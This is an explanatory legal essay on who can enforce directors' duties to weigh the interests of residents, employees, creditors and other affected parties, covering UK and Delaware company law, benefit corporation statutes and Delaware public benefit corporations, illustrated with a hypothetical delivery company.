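# Who Can Enforce a Duty to Weigh Other People's Interests: Companies, AI Developers and AI Systems

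## What does someone need in order to challenge how their interests were weighed?

A balancing duty is a legal or stated duty to weigh the interests of several groups against each other when making a decision. Company directors most often have one. In the United States, the directors of a benefit corporation, a for-profit company formed under a special statute, must consider employees, customers, the community and the environment as well as the shareholders. In the United Kingdom, the directors of every company must have regard to a similar list. Developers of AI systems now write comparable instructions into the documents that set out how their systems should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The people on these lists who do not own the company are affected parties, because its decisions still affect their interests. They can seldom do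 much about a decision that ignored their interests or weighed them badly, even where the duty is a legal one.

Suppose a delivery company sends forty lorries out of its depot every night. The directors can route them round a bypass or down a residential street, and the street saves about £300 a night in fuel. A manager's paper mentions that the residents will hear the lorries. The directors discuss this for a few minutes and choose the street, and the meeting's minutes record that they considered the impact on local residents.

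The directors are the decision-makers, and the shareholders, who own the company, gain when it saves fuel. The residents, the drivers, the customers waiting for parcels and the bank that lent the company money are affected parties. Burba (2017), in *To "B" or not to "B"*, an article on benefit corporations, makes the same distinction between shareholders, who hold an ownership interest, and creditors, employees and customers, who have some interest in what the company does but own none of it. The drivers and the bank have contracts and can sue if the company does not pay them, but the residents have no dealings with the company.

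### A duty owed to someone and a duty to consider them

If one of the lorries scrapes a resident's parked car, she can sue because the driver owed her a duty to take care. She decides whether to bring the claim, and any damages go to her. The directors had to consider the residents' interests when deciding about the noise, but a duty to consider gives the residents no claim if the directors ignore it.

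For example, section 172 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to do what he believes, in good faith, will best help the company to succeed "for the benefit of its members as a whole", who are usually the shareholders. In doing so he must "have regard" to a list of other matters, including employees' interests, relationships with suppliers and customers, and the company's impact on the community. The official notes to the Act call the principle "enlightened shareholder value" and describe the list as open-ended. According to a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons (2010), the government explained in 2007 that to "have regard to" something means to "think about" it.

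The section therefore requires directors only to consider the residents when making a decision for other people's benefit. Directors who considered them and chose the street anyway have met the duty, however poor the trade-off. Directors who never considered them have breached it, but they owe the duty to the company, which is £300 a night better off. Shareholders could in theory complain on the company's behalf, but Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, saw little reason to believe that stockholders will object to behaviour that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. The directors may therefore have breached their duty without anyone who objects having a claim.

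### Standing, rights of action and two kinds of suit

Lawyers divide the question of whether somebody may sue into several smaller ones, and a person can pass one and fail the next.

Standing is a particular person's right to bring a particular complaint before a court. A plaintiff in a US federal court must show that she has suffered or likely will suffer an injury, that the defendant's conduct is the likely cause, and that the relief she wants would likely redress it. Justice Antonin Scalia put this as a question the plaintiff must answer first, "What's it to you?", and the Supreme Court repeated it in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) (Americans United for Life, *FDA v. AHM Decision Analysis*, 2024). In that case, doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the US drug regulator's relaxed rules for mifepristone, an abortion drug that they neither prescribed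 nor used. The Court held unanimously that the doctors' objections, though sincere, did not amount to an injury, and that the harms they predicted to their practices were too speculative. It added that the lack of anyone else with standing "is not a reason to find standing", and that some issues may have to be left to the political process.

The residents would probably pass this test, because they lose sleep, the lorries cause it, and an order moving the lorries would end it. A noise charity in another city would fail even if it spent money on a campaign against the company, which is roughly how the medical associations had tried to pass.

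But a person with an injury also needs a law that lets her sue over it. If the rule she relies on comes from a statute, the statute must give her a private right of action, which allows private persons, and not only the state, to sue over a breach. Whether it does can depend on how it is worded, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd.* (2026) shows. Saba, an activist investor, claimed that several investment funds had broken a statutory rule that every share must carry equal voting rights. The Court held, six to three, that the provision Saba invoked gave private parties no right to sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a statute creates a private right when its language aims at protecting a particular class of persons, but not when it "focus[es] on the person regulated rather than the individuals protected."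 She added that when Congress has put a public agency in charge of enforcement, as it had here, judges have a further reason to infer that private parties may not sue.

A rule such as "directors shall consider the effects on the community" looks like the second sort of language, since it is about what directors do. The comparison is rough, because the ruling concerns federal statutes, while American company law is mostly state law and English courts have their own approach. But the residents face the same problem, since the law mentions them without giving them a right they can sue on.

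The statute in the Saba case does contain one provision under which investors can sue, and it illustrates the last distinction. A holder of a fund's securities may bring an action "on behalf of such company" over certain breaches of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that binds someone who manages another's affairs. This follows the pattern of a derivative suit, which a plaintiff brings for a wrong done to the company, and in which any recovery goes to the company. In a direct suit, the plaintiff sues over her own injury and keeps what she wins. A resident woken at three in the morning by a company's lorries wants a direct suit. If she owned shares in the company, she might be able to attempt a derivative suit, but any money recovered would go to the company.

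### Five requirements

Permission to sue is only part of what she needs. Grant and Keohane define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met their responsibilities in light of those standards, and to impose sanctions if they have not. All of this presupposes information, and some agreement about who is entitled to do the judging. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, stressed two conditions: information for those who hold power to account, and their ability to impose sanctions. For a person in the residents' position, the same elements become five practical requirements:

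1. Information: she can find out what the company decided, and on what grounds.
2. A right to complain: she is among the people whose complaint counts.
3. A body that hears the complaint, and that can overrule the company.
4. A standard by which that body can find the decision wrong.
5. A remedy worth having.

The residents know that lorries go past, but not that the company could have chosen a bypass, that the difference in cost was £300, or that the directors discussed it for a few minutes. Those facts are in board papers, which the company has no general duty to show them. Without the figure, they cannot even argue that the directors placed a low value on their sleep. Grant and Keohane thought that information might be the easiest part of accountability to supply, at least in world politics, but only if control over it does not stay with the people in power and those who authorised them,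 which is where it stays in the lorry case.

The directors' duty to consider the residents does not give the residents a right to complain, but other law may. The law of nuisance protects people against unreasonable interference with the use of their homes, such as noise, and neighbours do sue under it in their own names. The UK Supreme Court (2014) held the occupiers of a stadium and a motor-sports track liable to the owners of a nearby bungalow. In the High Court's *Bontoft v East Lindsey District Council* (2008), three claimants sought an injunction (a court order) to stop noise and vibration from refuse lorries. It is harder to win a claim over lorries that merely pass along a public road than over a stadium or a depot next door. Even a strong nuisance claim concerns how much noise reaches the bedroom, not whether the directors thought about the residents or weighed their interests fairly.

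The residents can take a nuisance claim to court, but a complaint about how the company weighed their interests can only go to the company itself. Its directors would then be judging their own decision, and, as Grant and Keohane remark, nobody can expect the powerful to hold themselves accountable. The company might set up a complaints line or hold a public meeting, and the residents could learn something that way, but nobody running either could overrule the directors and send the lorries round the bypass.

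Even if a court agreed to hear the complaint, the judge would need a standard to measure the decision against, and section 172 supplies mainly the director's own good-faith opinion of what will serve the company. A judge who would have chosen the bypass therefore has little ground for saying that the directors broke the rule. The benefit corporation statutes are not much firmer. Burba observes that they neither specify a procedure for "considering" interests nor explain how to rank them, so even ethically minded directors have a great deal of discretion. No rule establishes how to weigh fuel against residents' sleep. The judge could ask whether the directors thought about the residents at all, but one line in the minutes would be enough to show that they did.

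A real dispute came close to the imagined one. As Local Government Lawyer recounts it, a council gave permission for a commercial port in part of the old naval dockyard at Chatham, in Kent, knowing that the port would work round the clock and that vehicles could reach it only by two residential roads. Residents objected strongly, but the council decided that the economic benefits outweighed the disturbance. Within four years of the port's opening, almost 750 lorries a day were using the roads, and the council sued the port company to keep heavy lorries off them at night. The council lost. ICLR's law report, *Gillingham Borough Council v Medway (Chatham) Dock Co Ltd*, dates the judgment to July 1991 and lists the case under "serious disturbance to residents". The case note on *Gillingham Borough Council v Medway (Chatham) Dock Co Ltd* quotes Mr Justice Buckley, who observed that almost any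 new development will disturb some local people and asked, "Can they defeat the scheme simply by bringing an action in nuisance?" He accepted that planning permission is no licence to commit a nuisance, but held that this permission had changed the character of the neighbourhood. The planning decision that went against the residents had therefore also changed the standard by which the noise was later judged. English courts have since become less willing to let a planning permission settle a nuisance claim.

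A complaint can formally succeed and still achieve nothing if the remedy is inadequate. If a court told the directors to go back and consider the residents properly, they could do so, pick the same street and record the decision in more detail. The residents want the lorries moved to the bypass, or at least kept off the street in the small hours, or failing that a payment that reflects what they have lost. Remedies of this kind cost somebody money. The Gillingham council could have changed the planning permission instead of suing, but then it would have had to pay compensation. The size of the remedy also matters for the next decision. Grant and Keohane point out that accountability, unlike a veto, always operates after the fact, and restrains people in advance only because they expect a sanction. The delivery company saves roughly £110,000 a year by using the street, so a sanction that costs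 it less than this gives it no financial reason to change the route.

### Those who delegated the power, or those it affects

The right to complain raises a question of principle, which Grant and Keohane put as "Who is entitled to hold the powerful accountable?" They find two answers in the history of political thought. On the delegation model, power is legitimate because someone entrusted it to the holder for a purpose, and those who entrusted it should judge how it is used. On the participation model, people ought to have a say in the decisions that affect their lives, so those affected should be the judges. An election in a national democracy satisfies both models, because the voters are both the source of the government's power and the people it governs. Elsewhere, the two groups differ. Grant and Keohane's main example is the World Bank, which cannot easily answer both to the US Treasury,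 which helps to fund and control it, and to the poor people its projects affect.

The same distinction applies to the delivery company, where the shareholders entrusted the directors with management and the residents hear the lorries. If only delegation counts, the residents are not entitled to judge the directors, and their remedy is to persuade a legislature or council to restrict night traffic. Grant and Keohane think that looking only at delegation overlooks the many power-holders, including multinational firms, that were never delegated their power by the people it affects.

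Being affected is a poor test of who should have a say, because it includes almost everybody. Grant and Keohane note that if it were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. The £300 decision affects the residents, the customers whose deliveries stay cheap, the people who live beside the bypass, and rival firms that take the longer road. Citizenship determines who may take part in a state's decisions, but a company's neighbours have no equivalent. The American rules on standing can be read as one way to set a limit, since they require a person to have an injury of her own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. They would allow the residents to sue but exclude most of the others.

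People without a legal claim can still use publicity. Grant and Keohane recall that when activists attacked the sportswear firm Nike in the late 1990s over working conditions at its contractors, the firm had not necessarily broken any law, and the pressure worked through its reputation and its customers. They expect such pressure to work on firms with a brand to protect in consumer markets, and much less on anonymous ones. A haulier that carries parcels for other businesses is closer to the anonymous kind.

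Grant and Keohane conclude that an effective system should combine elements of both models. A balancing duty does so in a sense, because directors must consider the residents, as in the participation model, but the shareholders are the ones who may complain, as in the delegation model. One possible repair is to give the residents a claim of their own. Another is to appoint a surrogate enforcer, such as a public official or a guardian, to bring the claim for them, as the council at Gillingham did for its residents after first deciding against them.

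## Why can employees, customers and neighbours usually not sue a company's directors?

The directors who ignored the residents owed their duty to the company, as directors do for all their general duties under section 170 of the UK's Companies Act 2006. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, stated the standard rule that directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Neither rule extends these duties to employees, customers or neighbours.

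A breach therefore gives the company a claim against its own directors, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Few boards want to sue their own members. A shareholder may bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but courts treat this as an exception to the board's authority and attach conditions to it. Employees, customers and neighbours who own no shares cannot bring one.

### Suing on a company's behalf in Delaware

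Suppose the delivery company is a Delaware corporation and one of the residents wants to challenge the route. Section 327 of the state's General Corporation Law requires her to have owned shares when the directors chose the route, and the courts expect her to keep them until the case ends. If she buys a share after the lorries appear, she is too late to challenge the original decision.

Next she must ask the board to bring the claim itself, which lawyers call making a demand, or explain in detail why asking would be futile. Since *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), Delaware judges have asked whether each director gained personally from the decision, faces a substantial likelihood of liability over it, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. The shareholder may skip the demand only if at least one of these is true of at least half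 the board. None of the lorry company's directors made any money from the street route, so she would have to ask them, and they would say no.

The court would then review their refusal under the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, disinterested directors who act in good faith. She would rarely overcome that rule. Even when a suit goes ahead, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate it and ask the court to end it. Such committees do not always succeed. Laster recounts *Joy v. North* (1982), in which a bank's board had gone along with repeated loans to a property developer who was visibly in trouble. A federal appeals court refused to end the case because it thought the plaintiff had a good chance of winning. That plaintiff was complaining about money the bank had lost, whereas the lorry company has lost nothing.

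Many employees own shares in their employer, but the shares do not help them with complaints about how they are treated as employees. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), which Laster also describes, a company was about to sell a business for around $700 a share. Before the sale closed, the board used a contractual right to buy back retired executives' shares at their book value of $162.46, which left about $60 million more for the other stockholders. Two of the retired executives sued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed them no fiduciary duty over the buy-back, because the company's right came from a contract with them and did not apply to its shares generally.

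### The English procedure and *ClientEarth v Shell*

English law is more lenient about when a shareholder bought her shares. Under section 260 of the Companies Act, she may start a derivative claim over events that happened before she bought them, so a campaign group can buy shares in order to bring a claim. But she needs the court's permission to continue, and the judge must dismiss her application at the outset if her own evidence does not show a prima facie case for granting it. Under section 263, the court must also refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not continue the claim, or if the company has authorised or ratified the conduct. Otherwise the judge weighs several factors, including the shareholder's good faith and the views of members with no personal interest in the matter.

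ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, tried this with 27 of Shell's roughly seven billion shares. It alleged that eleven directors had mismanaged the risk climate change posed to the company. Shell aimed for net zero emissions by 2050 but had no interim target for cutting the total emissions from customers' use of its products, and was still investing in new oil and gas projects. The charity also argued that the directors had no plan to obey a Dutch court's 2021 order to cut emissions by 45% by 2030 (overturned on appeal in 2024). The judge dismissed the claim in May 2023 after reading the papers, and again in July after a hearing (Trower, 2023, *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*).

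Trower's reasons cover most of the obstacles an outsider would face. Section 172 requires good faith, so a director who honestly holds an unreasonable belief about the company's interests does not breach it. Section 174, the duty of care, has an objective element, but Trower required ClientEarth to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach. The charity had no admissible expert evidence of that. Its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who acknowledged that he had no expertise in climate science or oil price forecasting. ClientEarth had also looked only at climate risk, while the directors had to balance it against everything else the business faced, and it was up to them to decide how much weight each factor deserved.

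ClientEarth wanted a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an order requiring them to adopt a lawful climate strategy. Trower thought the order was too vague for a court to police, and he saw no legitimate purpose in the declaration. Shareholders who wanted to criticise the directors could do so by voting at a general meeting. In 2021, 88.4% of the votes cast backed Shell's transition strategy, and in 2022, 80% backed a progress report on it. Holders of about 0.17% of the shares supported the lawsuit.

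The judge accepted that ClientEarth honestly believed its claim was good for Shell. But he inferred from how small its holding was, compared with the cost and scale of the case, that its real interest was not in benefiting Shell. He held that a shareholder is not acting in good faith if it would not have sued without a wish to advance its own policy agenda.

The claim might have failed for lack of expert evidence alone, so the case gives little indication of how a better-prepared one would fare. The reasoning on motive is a bigger obstacle for affected parties, because they would nearly always be suing for their own sake. ClientEarth could raise damage to the climate only by presenting it as damage to Shell's long-term value. A resident with one share would likewise have to argue that the lorries harmed the delivery company.

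### Laws that permit directors to consider other people

During the takeover battles of the 1980s, many American states began to pass constituency statutes, which let directors of ordinary companies consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Under section 717(b) of New York's Business Corporation Law, a director "shall be entitled to consider" the effects of the company's actions on its employees, retired employees, customers and creditors, and on the communities where it does business. But the same paragraph provides that nothing in it "shall create any duties owed by any director to any person or entity" to consider those interests or give them any particular weight. Pennsylvania's legislature specified that only the company, or a shareholder acting on its behalf, may enforce the board's duty.

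Such a law protects directors from shareholders. If the lorry company's board chose the bypass and a shareholder objected to the cost of £110,000 a year, the directors could cite the statute in their defence. The residents could not use it to challenge a decision to use the street.

Some legislators may have hoped that directors would use the freedom anyway. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita (2021), examined more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states with these statutes. The directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders, and often benefits for executives and for themselves, but seldom obtained any limits on the buyer's freedom to lay people off. Company sales are a good test because the board has bargaining power and employees' jobs are often at risk.

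Delaware never passed a constituency statute, and its courts give directors less freedom to consider other groups than those statutes do. In *Unocal* (1985), the state's Supreme Court let directors who were resisting a takeover consider its impact on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community. A year later, in *Revlon*, it added that the shareholders must benefit too, and that concern for other groups is inappropriate once the board is selling the company to the highest bidder. Revlon's directors had favoured a bidder that promised to support the market value of notes the company had issued. The noteholders could not have sued to make them do this, but a rival bidder sued, claiming that the directors had breached their duties to the shareholders, and won.

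### Creditors, when the money runs out

Creditors come closest to an exception. The leading Delaware case is *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation, Inc. v. Gheewalla*. A start-up called Clearwire agreed to buy radio spectrum licences for more than $24 million from several holders, including the foundation. According to VanHofwegen, the foundation kept its licences off the market for Clearwire's sake. The spectrum market then collapsed and Clearwire ran out of money. The foundation sued some of Clearwire's directors, arguing that the company had been insolvent or close to it and that the directors had favoured a major shareholder's agenda.

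According to FindLaw's summary of *N. Am. Catholic Educ. Programming Found., Inc. v. Gheewalla*, the Delaware Supreme Court held in May 2007 that creditors cannot bring direct claims for breach of fiduciary duty, whether the company is insolvent or only near insolvency. Once the company is insolvent, they may bring a derivative suit.

Laster explains the reason with an example. A company is worth $100 and owes $40 to secured lenders, $10 to a second group of lenders and $20 to unsecured creditors, which leaves $30 for the shareholders. If its value falls to $60, the first two groups still get their $50, the unsecured creditors get $10 of their $20, and the shareholders get nothing. Any further loss falls on the unsecured creditors, who have joined the shareholders as claimants on whatever is left. Delaware law lets people in that position sue derivatively. In practice every creditor of the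 company gets this right, because courts would struggle to establish exactly whose debts the company's value no longer covered on a given day. Creditors may enforce only the directors' duty to the company, so they benefit only when the company pays its debts in the usual order.

English law makes creditors' interests part of directors' duty, but only late in a company's decline. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2022) recounts that in May 2009 the directors of a company called AWA paid a €135 million dividend to its only shareholder, Sequana. The dividend wiped out almost all of a larger debt that Sequana owed AWA. AWA was solvent then but faced a bill of uncertain size for river pollution, and it went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. BTI, a company that had acquired AWA's legal claims, argued that the directors should have protected AWA's creditors. *BTI 2014 LLC (Appellant)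 v Sequana SA and others (Respondents)* (2022) was the UK Supreme Court's first chance to decide whether a "creditor duty" exists and when it begins.

The justices held that directors can have a duty to consider creditors' interests, but unanimously dismissed BTI's appeal. South Square's *Update on BTI v Sequana* (2022), a note from a barristers' chambers, explains that directors owe no separate duty to creditors. Instead, the company's own interests expand to include those of its creditors as a body when it is insolvent or bordering on insolvency. A summary on Global Insolvency adds cases where an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. A real risk of insolvency at some later date is not enough, and AWA faced only that risk when it paid the dividend.

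The claim still belongs to the company. A liquidator or administrator normally brings it, or somebody who has bought it, as BTI had. In a liquidation, section 212 of the Insolvency Act 1986 also lets a creditor ask the court to make a director repay or compensate the company.

An employee with unpaid wages is also a creditor, and so is a resident who has won damages for noise but has not been paid. Both could benefit from these rules, up to the amount they are owed. But the employee could not use the rules to contest her dismissal, and the resident could not use them to get the lorries moved.

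### A shareholder who tried to sue for harm outside the company

James McRitchie, a veteran shareholder activist, sued the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and controlling shareholder. He was trying to extend shareholders' claims against directors to cover harm to everyone else. According to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), he had the support of The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that encourages investors to look after the market as a whole.

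Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that also own small stakes in many other companies, so their returns depend mainly on the whole economy and very little on Meta. If Meta raises its profits in a way that damages the economy, they may lose more on their other holdings than they gain on Meta. McRitchie argued that directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors, and so must consider the harm a business does to others.

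He alleged a great deal of harm. Press reports based on internal documents suggested that Instagram had worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and that a change to Facebook's algorithm had spread angry and misleading posts. In 2021, Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares, compared with $5 billion on the safety measures that its board cited in its defence.

Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. On a motion to dismiss he had to accept the factual allegations as true, so he was not doubting the harm to users. Meta's directors agreed that they managed the company for the benefit of its shareholders as holders of Meta shares, and he held that Delaware law requires this. He thought the point was so basic that no earlier court had felt the need to state it. In *Unocal* and *Revlon*, the judges had considered only what shareholders stood to gain or lose in the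 company concerned, and the retired executives in *Nemec* had lost because they were not complaining as shareholders.

Laster also doubted that the rule would achieve what McRitchie hoped. He cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in several competing firms would gain if all of them cut output and raised prices. Directors serving that investor would harm customers. Companies that disliked the rule could also incorporate in another state, and founders who liked it could already write it into their company's charter. Laster called harm to outsiders a serious concern, and wrote of a world without such harm that he "would like to live in that world", but he thought company law was the wrong tool.

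Even if the lawsuit had succeeded, the teenage girls on Instagram would still have had no claim. Meta's directors would have owed their duty to diversified shareholders, and the girls' distress would have counted only as far as it reduced the value of those shareholders' portfolios.

### The case for the rule, and its critics

Defenders of shareholder-only enforcement argue that everyone else has other protection. Lenders and employees have contracts, customers have consumer law, and neighbours have nuisance, planning and environmental law. Shareholders get only what remains after everyone else is paid, so they depend on the directors' loyalty in a way the others do not. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2012 that nobody should be surprised when companies pursue profit by every legal means, and that the remedy is stronger regulation. Delaware's courts support such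 regulation by treating a director who knowingly makes a company break the law for profit as disloyal, which allows shareholders to sue.

Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, has long disputed this division of labour, notably in *The Failure of Corporate Law* (2006). Employees build up skills and ties that are worth most at one firm, and no contract can foresee everything the firm may later do to them. Regulators usually act after the harm has appeared, and with less information than the managers who caused it. He therefore sees company law as a regulatory tool that could change decisions before they do damage.

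Strine has moved some way towards the critics. By 2021, as Laster notes, he was arguing that companies use their power to weaken the political process that is supposed to regulate them. This is the most damaging reply, since it means that companies partly control the protection that the rule relies on to restrain them. However, Strine's proposals gave directors more room to respect other groups without giving those groups a general right to sue.

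Another argument is that if everyone a decision affects could sue, every decision would be open to challenge, whichever way it went. Whether the lorries used the street or the bypass, the people living beside that route could sue. Judges would have to weigh lost sleep against extra fuel, a task for which Trower described the court as "ill-equipped" even when the plaintiff is a shareholder.

Critics can answer that courts already have ways to turn away weak claims by shareholders, and could use them on other people's claims too. Burba, writing about benefit corporations, proposed letting a small, clearly distinguishable group sue if it has a special interest in the company's public purpose. Other groups could only petition the state attorney general, who would take up only particularly egregious cases, and outside plaintiffs would have to prove their claims by clear and convincing evidence.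 Canada already has an oppression remedy that courts can open to some people who are not shareholders. The floodgates argument therefore supports limits on who may sue and over what, but does not by itself justify excluding everyone except shareholders. If the filter is strict, though, the residents might do no better with a right to ask permission to sue than ClientEarth, a shareholder that did not get past the first stage.

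Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the best-known argument for the rule in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They wrote that a manager told by law to serve two masters "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither", because he can answer any complaint from one by pointing to the interests of the other. The lorry company's directors could tell shareholders that they chose the bypass for the residents, or tell residents that they chose the street for the shareholders. If their real reason was to keep the lorries away from their own homes, it would be hard to prove.

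Greenfield replies that people in responsible positions often serve several interests. Trustees must be fair to beneficiaries who want different things, and directors of an English company on the edge of insolvency must now consider both its shareholders and its creditors. Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell quoted by the Cato Institute, argued that shareholders have little legal control over directors anyway, because the business judgment rule leaves managers of public companies with no enforceable legal duty to maximise shareholder value. Her claim fits routine decisions better than sales of companies, since Revlon's directors lost a case over a sale. If she is broadly right, shareholders control directors mainly through methods such as electing the board, paying executives in shares and selling to a bidder who will replace the directors.

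Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) start from those other means in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. They argue that company leaders have little reason to protect anyone else beyond what serves shareholder value, because directors' and executives' careers and pay depend on shareholders. They tested this on a 2019 statement in which more than 180 American chief executives promised to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities. Of the 48 companies that answered their question about it, 47 said that the board had not approved the decision to sign. Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the signatories did not expect to run their companies differently, since a real change of purpose would have gone to the board.

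The two authors side with neither Greenfield nor the directors. They think wider discretion would make leaders less accountable to shareholders without helping anybody else, and could take the pressure off governments to pass laws that would help. Their evidence is strong against constituency statutes and voluntary promises, which don't change directors' incentives. We can learn much less from it about what directors would do if employees or neighbours could sue them.

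## Who can enforce the balancing duty in a benefit corporation, and how have courts applied it?

A benefit corporation statute requires directors to consider people whom a constituency statute only allows them to consider, but it does much less to change who can bring a claim if directors fail to do so.

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute in 2010. Most states that followed used a model drafted by Bill Clark, a lawyer at Drinker Biddle, according to Murray's *Social Enterprise Innovation* (2014). The model comes from B Lab, a private non-profit that also certifies businesses as "B Corps". People often confuse this certification with benefit corporation status, but B Lab will certify an ordinary company or a partnership, and certification does not in itself change what the law requires of directors.

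### The model legislation

Under the model, a benefit corporation must pursue a general public benefit, meaning a material positive effect on society and the environment taken as a whole. It may also choose specific benefits to pursue. Its directors must consider how each decision affects shareholders, customers, workers at the company and its suppliers, the communities where those businesses operate, and the local and global environment. Directors need not put any of these first unless the company's articles of incorporation, its founding document, commit it to a priority.

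The directors of a delivery company formed under such a law would therefore have to consider the residents of the street, who belong to one of its communities. They could choose either the street or the bypass, even if the bypass cost the shareholders money. Under the model legislation, a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person is a beneficiary of the company's public benefit. The directors must therefore consider the residents' interests, but the residents have no claim of their own, much as under section 172 in the UK.

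Prince reproduces Section 305 in *B Lab Statutory Model*, part of a textbook on company formation. The section prohibits anyone from suing over the company's failure to pursue its public benefit, or over a breach of any duty in the statute, except in a benefit enforcement proceeding, a lawsuit the statute creates for this purpose. The prohibition covers only claims under the statute, so a resident can still sue for nuisance.

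Under the statute, the company cannot be liable for money damages for failing to pursue or create a public benefit. A separate clause protects disinterested directors from paying damages themselves. A successful plaintiff can therefore expect at most a court order, such as one to consider the residents properly or publish an overdue report, and the company keeps whatever it saved in the meantime.

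Section 305 also limits who may begin a proceeding. The company may do so if its board agrees. Otherwise, the plaintiffs must sue derivatively and must have owned at least 2% of a class of the company's shares when the disputed decision was made, or at least 5% of a parent company. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the required percentage. Section 305 does not list employees, customers or neighbours among those who may sue.

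Michael Dorff, a law professor who wrote a book on benefit corporations, calls the statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026) agrees in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* but is less optimistic about the statutes, which he thinks at best make responsible behaviour easier for companies that already want it. The narrow list of eligible plaintiffs is one of several reasons why proceedings are so rare.

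### Letting a company name its own plaintiffs

States have changed the list of who can begin a proceeding when adopting the model. California sets no minimum shareholding, so a person with one share can begin one. Massachusetts and the District of Columbia also allow any shareholder, or any director acting alone, to do so, according to the statute published by the Massachusetts Legislature and FindLaw's copy of the District's code. Under the Virginia Code, the proceeding can also enforce the company's obligation to publish an annual report on its public benefit.

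All four of these laws also allow a proceeding by "other persons" whom the company has named in its articles or bylaws or, in Massachusetts, in a shareholder agreement. This option matters more to affected parties, since the people named need not own shares. Earlier versions of the model included it, but the text that Prince reproduces omits both this entry and the one for directors.

The delivery company could use the option to let a residents' association sue whenever the company sends lorries down its members' street at night. It could also name a trade union or an environmental charity. Burba wanted legislatures to give some outsiders a right like this, and here a company can grant one voluntarily.

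The association would still be suing on the company's behalf over a duty owed to the company, and it could not recover damages for lost sleep. The option would not change the directors' duty, which is to consider the residents. The founders would have to persuade investors to accept lawsuits from people with no money in the business, and shareholders could normally amend the articles later to remove the right to sue.

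If a state's statute omits the option to add plaintiffs, a company probably cannot add them through its articles. A bill from the Maine Legislature, which follows the form of the model, provides that the articles may not limit, override or be inconsistent with the statute. If the statute allows only shareholders with holdings above a certain size to bring proceedings, an article that also allows neighbours to do so would seem inconsistent with it.

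The benefit corporation model's more practical contribution is making companies publish information. The *Montana Benefit Corporation Act*, for example, requires a company to prepare and distribute a benefit report every year. A resident could learn from the report what the company claims to do for its neighbours, but probably not that the bypass cost £300 a night more.

### Delaware's version

Delaware wrote its own statute in 2013 rather than adopt the model, and it calls these companies public benefit corporations (PBCs). According to Penn State's textbook chapter *Benefit Corporations*, Delaware asks for a more specific statement of purpose in the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) than the model does, but describes the directors' duties in more general terms. Some Delaware companies have reportedly copied B Lab's general statement into their charters, which makes the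 difference smaller.

The current text is in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a manner that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

"Balances" sounds more demanding than "considers", because directors can consider an interest and then give it no weight. Section 365(b) removes much of that difference by providing that directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because of an interest that the company's conduct affects. The first category includes the people a company was set up to help, and the second includes the residents.

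Section 365(b) also contains a safe harbour. When a decision involves the balancing duty, the law treats a director as having met her fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if she was informed and disinterested, and if the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is a low bar, because a decision passes if even one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

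Delaware companies may put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a PBC director who fails to balance but has no conflict of interest does not count as disloyal or in bad faith for the purposes of such a clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing decisions.

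Anyone who wants to enforce the balancing duty must then satisfy section 367, which requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. Plaintiffs suing a company worth $10 billion would therefore need $2 million of shares if it were listed and $200 million if it were not. The threshold therefore matters for highly valued PBCs such as the AI developer Anthropic.

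The 2% ownership threshold once seemed to apply only to derivative suits, and Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists the section under that heading. The text now covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balance, so a stockholder cannot avoid the threshold by presenting the complaint as her own injury. If she sues derivatively, she must also meet the ordinary conditions for a derivative suit.

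A Delaware PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its public benefit and on the interests of the people it affects. It does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to, and the law does not require it to use an outside standard or obtain a certificate.

### The rule on selling a company

For thirteen years, no Delaware judge explained in a written decision what these provisions require of directors when control of a PBC changes hands. The first such decision came in July 2026, in a case about whether the board must get the best price for control.

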